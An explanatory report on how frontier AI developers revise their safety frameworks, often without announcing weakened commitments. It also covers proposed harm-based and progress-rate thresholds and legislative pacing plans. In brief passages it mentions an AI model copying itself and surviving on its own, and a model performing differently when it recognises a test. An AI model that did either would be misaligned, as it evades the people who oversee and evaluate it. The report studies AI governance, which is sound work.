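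The first step was to find what had happened to each commitment. The developer could have kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who must act
- how firmly the company is bound
- what it must disclose
- what follows from a test result

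The second step was to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, and ask whether a reader of that account alone would learn of the change. For example:

| Code | Change | What the developer published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "do not release" for high-risk models with "deploy with mitigations" | Its changelog states the change |
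| Partly announced | Microsoft now reviews its framework at least once a year instead of every six months | Its changelog mentions "adjusting" the timing, but not that reviews became less frequent |
| Silent | OpenAI weakened a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, leaving only an optional clause on outside evaluation | None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions it |

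A few changes went both ways. Zhu coded these as weakened.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent:

Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

For a third of the changes, then, the developer indicated the general area but left readers to find the change themselves. The rates varied between revisions:

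| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

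The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Some developers also replaced a file without changing its version number. In one such replacement, Meta narrowed its framework's scope by deleting the words that covered models matching, but not exceeding, the most advanced ones.

Itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61%, slightly better than the 70% for prose accounts, but with only eight pairs the difference could easily be chance. Longer accounts were not clearly better, but developers that listed more separate items tended to leave less unannounced.

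Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change from the previous version, for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. As a test, Zhu traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries clearly identified only three.

### Which way the changes went

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to just under half. That calculation is generous to the developers, because a new statement that the company "may consider" something would offset the loss of a firm promise.

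Developers also mentioned weakenings less often in their accounts. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent. But the same people usually write about all the changes in a revision, so those changes are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

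On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

### How far to trust the count

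Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, assisted with the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The same model then repeated the full coding three times. Where any repeat disagreed with Zhu, Zhu examined the entry again and new instances of the model coded it without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, so a model from a different developer would have been a better check.

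The models' codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less closely on whether a developer had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the two additional models scored about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate in the sample was 58% using Zhu's codes, and 52% and 55% using the models' codes.

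The lenient rate is the less stable of the two headline figures. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But Zhu also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis, so independent human coders need to check even the strict rate. Zhu has released the documents and codes for others to use.

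The rates also depend on the unit counted. If a developer splits one commitment into three and mentions none of them, that counts as three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu did not apply the method to any other industry's standards, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

### The defence that early thresholds were guesses

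The developers say their first thresholds were provisional and that they always expected to correct them. DeepMind says its framework is based on "early and evolving research". Anthropic points out that language models were little more than chat programs in 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks.

Some of Anthropic's corrections support this defence. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company explained that it had chosen this trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. It had since decided that a model at the level first specified would not need those safeguards, so it made the trigger a checkpoint for further tests. Readers can compare the two rules and dispute the company's reason for the change.

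Anthropic also disclosed that it had not fully kept some of its rules. Its first policy required an evaluation every three months, and in 2024 one set finished three days late. The policy also required tests to include a safety buffer, so that they would give warning before a model trained with six times as much compute became dangerous, but the tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests. It dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could yet predict abilities precisely enough to justify a number. Both reasons are sensible, but when a company rewrites rules it has broken, someone outside the company needs to check whether the rule or the company was at fault.

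Zhu found far more loosening than tightening of existing commitments. If the first thresholds were honest guesses, one might expect about as many to prove too loose as too strict. The imbalance could still reflect honest correction if the early guesses were deliberately cautious, as the zero limit for volcanic ash was. Developers may also correct a gap by adding a new commitment instead of strengthening an old one, so additions matter too.

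The defence doesn't apply to the largest change, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. The company withdrew the promise because it no longer thought it wise to bind itself when its competitors had not done the same. The promise was not an estimate of what models could do, and no test result contradicted it.

### Legal duties and the case for listing every change

Two sets of rules now require large developers to explain revisions to their frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. When signatories update a framework, they must include a changelog saying how and why it changed, and send the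 update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing. A developer could comply by explaining that it had made its safeguards "less prescriptive", without telling readers which safeguards had changed. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those published afterwards. The sample is too small to show the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

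Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and make the list easy to check against the text. This would take companies little work, because they already know what they changed. The proposal resembles the rule in *Fox*, which requires a federal agency to acknowledge when it changes a policy. The models agreed closely on which changes were material, which suggests that developers could apply a written definition fairly consistently.

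A redline would satisfy Zhu's proposal, but readers might still struggle to use it. The redline for version 3.1 contained 15 blocks of edits, six of which were editorial, and Anthropic did not indicate the direction of two of the five material changes anywhere in its publications. After a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark almost every line. A plain-language list of changes would be more useful than a redline alone.

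A duty to list changes could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since fewer specific commitments would mean fewer changes to report. SB 53 may already encourage this. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework but does not make clear what counts as a violation.

Some developers now put their legal commitments in a separate document, so a duty that applied only to that document might not cover changes to the main framework. Anthropic's separate document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has an itemised changelog that goes beyond what SB 53 requires. By July 2026 the document was in its fourth version, but Anthropic had removed the first three from the site where it published them, so outsiders could not compare the changelog with the earlier texts.

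## Proposals for deriving AI thresholds from harm and from the rate of progress

Few AI developers have said how much harm they would risk before holding a model back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended first choosing a tolerable level of risk, then using it to help set capability thresholds.

A risk threshold combines a likelihood with a severity. For example, a regulator might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Other industries already have such limits. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a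 million.

To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, analysts trace how a model could lead to a given harm and estimate how the risk grows with the model's capabilities. The capability threshold is the point at which the estimated risk passes the risk threshold. American earthquake codes similarly derive their design values from a target risk of collapse.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and companies would have an incentive to underestimate it. Still, a company that sets a tolerable level of risk in advance can't so easily decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. The researchers consider regulators the most legitimate people to set that level, since doing so requires weighing possible harm against a model's benefits and the cost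 of safeguards.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put this approach into practice. They wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could check. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate a year's expected harm:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

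They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and multiply the total by a number that reflects who can use the model.

Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Consider ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at a cost of $4 million each. That makes $100 billion. They assume that public access to the model would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed:

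Harm with AI = $100 billion + (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million) = $112 billion

Added harm = $112 billion − $100 billion = $12 billion

The harm without AI cancels out because the calculation applies the model's help only to the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
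|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
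| Elite attacks, such as on power grids | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The total assumes that the developer offers the model through a public API, a service that any customer's software can connect to. Other forms of release get a different multiplier:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
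| Anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through a public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than that much damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. To bring the added harm from $67.9 billion a year to below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access allows. The comparison is loose because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes.

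### How far one input moves the answer

Most of these inputs are the researchers' own guesses, as they acknowledge. The main exception is the total cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, which comes from a separate study. They chose the attempts, success rates and costs for each type of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to that total. The study's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm rises and falls in proportion:

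| Yearly cost of cybercrime | Added harm from public access | Exposure that keeps harm under $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

A developer that cut exposure to 3% would be well within the limit under the lowest of the three estimates, but four times over it under the highest. Public access exceeds the limit under all three.

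The model's measured ability has little effect on the estimated total harm. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, and using that 20% rate lowers the total only to $55.9 billion. With no successes, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from common crimes that the test doesn't measure. The calculation therefore can't show what test score would make a model too dangerous to release.

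The researchers also estimated the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of success at each phase, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They did not resolve the discrepancy.

The conclusion about vetted customers is less certain than the one about public access. Nobody has measured the multipliers for vetted access, and if they are a little more than three times too low, the added harm passes $1 billion. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which the researchers expect to be greatest against common crimes. But even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from those crimes, about $18 billion a year would remain.

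### A trigger based on a simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network within 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done this. They use the dollar figures from the harm calculation to explain why the ability matters and which forms of release need scrutiny, but the trigger doesn't depend on them.

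Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards. In practice, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as high-risk under its own cyber threshold and restricted access to some abilities. Anthropic had removed the cyber category from its policy two months before Mythos Preview, so it had no cyber threshold to apply.

The researchers chose "more than zero" because any other success rate would be harder to defend. But whether a model crosses this threshold depends on the number of trials. A model that completes the attack one time in 20 has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 trials, and a 92% chance in 50. The researchers would therefore fix the number of trials in advance.

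The proposal also requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky success doesn't trigger the rule. This doesn't work, because one success is enough to put the lower end of the chosen Clopper–Pearson interval above zero. Requiring it to be above 1% would mean at least two successes in ten trials, but then someone would have to justify the 1%.

The token limit is part of this threshold, just as five minutes of quiet rest before a reading is part of a blood pressure threshold. Models do better on the simulated attack when they can use more tokens, and testers have not yet found a point where the improvement stops, so a model that fails every trial at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

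### Why there is no number for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same equation but count casualties instead of dollars, and they put no numbers into it. Criminals attempt millions of cyberattacks a year, so researchers can check their estimates against records. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to leave a usable record of attempts, success rates or casualties, so experts can estimate all three but nobody can test the estimates.

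There is also no equivalent of the simulated cyberattack. A suitable test would have to cover the whole process, be hard enough to distinguish the best models, and be independently validated. Tests with questions about planning an attack no longer distinguish between models because models already do so well on them.

Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps experts, come closer to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and a model may perform differently if it recognises a test.

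The stage at which a model helps also matters. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Perfecting a stage that already succeeds nine times in ten raises the overall chance by only a ninth, while improving a stage that succeeds once in a hundred can raise it far more. Models have so far helped most with information, and the physical and hands-on stages remain the main obstacles. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are beginning to reduce those obstacles.

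One proposal describes a threshold that could be set if the data were available. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate the overall effect many times to allow for uncertainty. The threshold could apply when the model doubled the chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations, as long as the gains came from the physical and hands-on stages.

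Even then, the threshold would be for mass-casualty attacks. A model could fall below it and still help someone kill more than 50 people, which SB 53 already counts as catastrophic.

### Detecting a break from the trend

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead. They start from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's applies when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's applies when AI makes two years of progress in one. If "several months" means three, both thresholds require the same amount of extra progress:

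OpenAI: (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 extra year of progress

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 extra year of progress

The researchers propose a common threshold of five times the trend rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compare each company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier.

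Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, 134 days earlier:

Recent rate = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Earlier trend = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Progress was 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. The trend is based on only two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio is less certain than it looks.

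A company whose progress ran at four times the trend for a whole year would never trigger the common threshold, even though it would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as either company's threshold requires. The researchers chose a number that all three leading companies could accept, but their acceptance isn't evidence that progress just below that number is safe.

A faster rate of progress does not prove that AI caused the acceleration, since the company might have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because defenders have less time to prepare. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.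 That rate is close to Anthropic's own threshold but far below the common threshold.

### The moving baseline

The trend threshold needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every year, from 16 points a year to 32, 64 and then 128. Progress in the fourth year is eight times as fast as in the first but only twice as fast as in the third, so a fivefold threshold measured against the previous year would never be reached. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the baseline at 2018–2024 or at 2024 alone. Google DeepMind removed its fixed dates in 2025.

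Estimates of harm have a similar problem. The researchers treat $500 billion as the cost of cybercrime without AI, but the estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals could already use AI models, so it probably includes some AI-assisted crime. If analysts update it each year, harm caused by earlier models will become part of the baseline for later ones.

The baseline moves even faster when a developer considers only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to the risk from models already available. Suppose regulators allow each release to add up to $10 billion a year in expected harm, and five companies in turn release models that each add $8 billion. Every release complies, but together they add $40 billion a year. OpenAI and DeepMind already take competitors' models into account when they assess their own. By contrast, OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares the help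 a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools, so later releases don't change the comparison.

Marginal risk can show whether withholding a model would prevent much harm, but not whether the total risk is acceptable. Standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone assesses a particular product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

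### Evidence that would change the numbers

Anterola and colleagues list the evidence each part of their proposal needs and who might provide it:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence needed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm from cybercrime | Comparison of damage estimates with reported losses | Economists who study cybercrime |
| Harm from each type of attack | Victim surveys, and records of breaches and ransomware | Holders of incident data |
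| Multipliers for release | Tests of identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft | Independent auditors |
| Simulated cyberattack | Repeated tests of models from several companies | Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Biological risk | Structured expert estimates for each stage | Biosecurity experts |
| Rate of progress | Checks on the index, and on whether AI caused any acceleration | Researchers who study AI progress |

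The evidence on release would have the most practical effect, because it could reverse the conclusion about vetted access. Developers hold much of this evidence, including records of how often people get past their identity checks or misuse accounts. Anterola and colleagues say an auditor would need access to those records, and that no existing body can enforce a threshold shared by all companies. They also expect the incident reports required by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act to improve the estimates of harm.

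### The draft bill's threshold for blocking a model

Anthropic's draft US federal bill of October 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same amounts for a different purpose, to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for.

One objection is that this threshold is too high. Officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and tests can't yet reliably measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. By the time the evidence was clear, someone might already have misused or stolen the model. The threshold could also miss widespread smaller crimes if, like SB 53, it counts each incident separately. In the cyber example, nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from crimes that cost $550,000 or less each.

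In the bill's defence, blocking a model is a drastic step, and a narrow power protects companies from arbitrary decisions. Officials could still use weaker measures, such as compulsory testing, at lower levels of risk. Fifty deaths is also low compared with the pandemic-scale disasters in some of the companies' own thresholds.

That defence works better for the amounts than for the word "imminent", which makes the power hard to use in time. The wording also gives no probability, although the expected loss from $1 billion in damage is $10 million at a 1% chance and $500 million at a 50% chance. A risk threshold like those Koessler and colleagues describe would state how likely the damage has to be.

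The FRONTIER Act bases its full licensing scheme on a company's revenue and research spending, not on risk. A licensing authority could add a harm threshold to those tests, using company size to decide whom to examine and expected harm to decide what to permit.

### Amodei's proposal to link development to safeguards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed broader powers than those in his company's draft bill. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow improvements in AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reported that he favoured checkpoints, at which a model that reached a set level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

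On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five:

- Companies must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
- The government or approved third parties must test and audit models, and officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
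- Independent evaluators must have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials can extend the wait.
- Officials can stop training or deployment if a model reaches a given level of ability without safeguards to match.

The second and fifth principles would let officials act without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the fifth, they could act once a model reached the relevant level if its safeguards were weak. But lawmakers would still have to define the levels, the safeguards, and what makes a risk unacceptable.

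In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would constrain an uncooperative company. He points out that Anthropic already writes one framework for SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. He asks who would judge whether a report was good enough. He says embedded evaluators could be part of the answer, but that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

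The waiting period would limit how often AI could contribute to its own improvement. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The wait wouldn't limit how much a model improved in each round, so a threshold on the rate of progress could complement it.

Anthropic has begun with a trial wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year on the same assumption. Its three leading models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview came out 73 and 61 days apart, so the wait would have covered about a fifth of each gap. Amodei calls the wait a first small step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly inadequate and says development needs to stop rather than slow down slightly. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor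 desirable.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to allow more time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what the company intends). It says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't sufficient by then, though for now the company itself decides whether they are.
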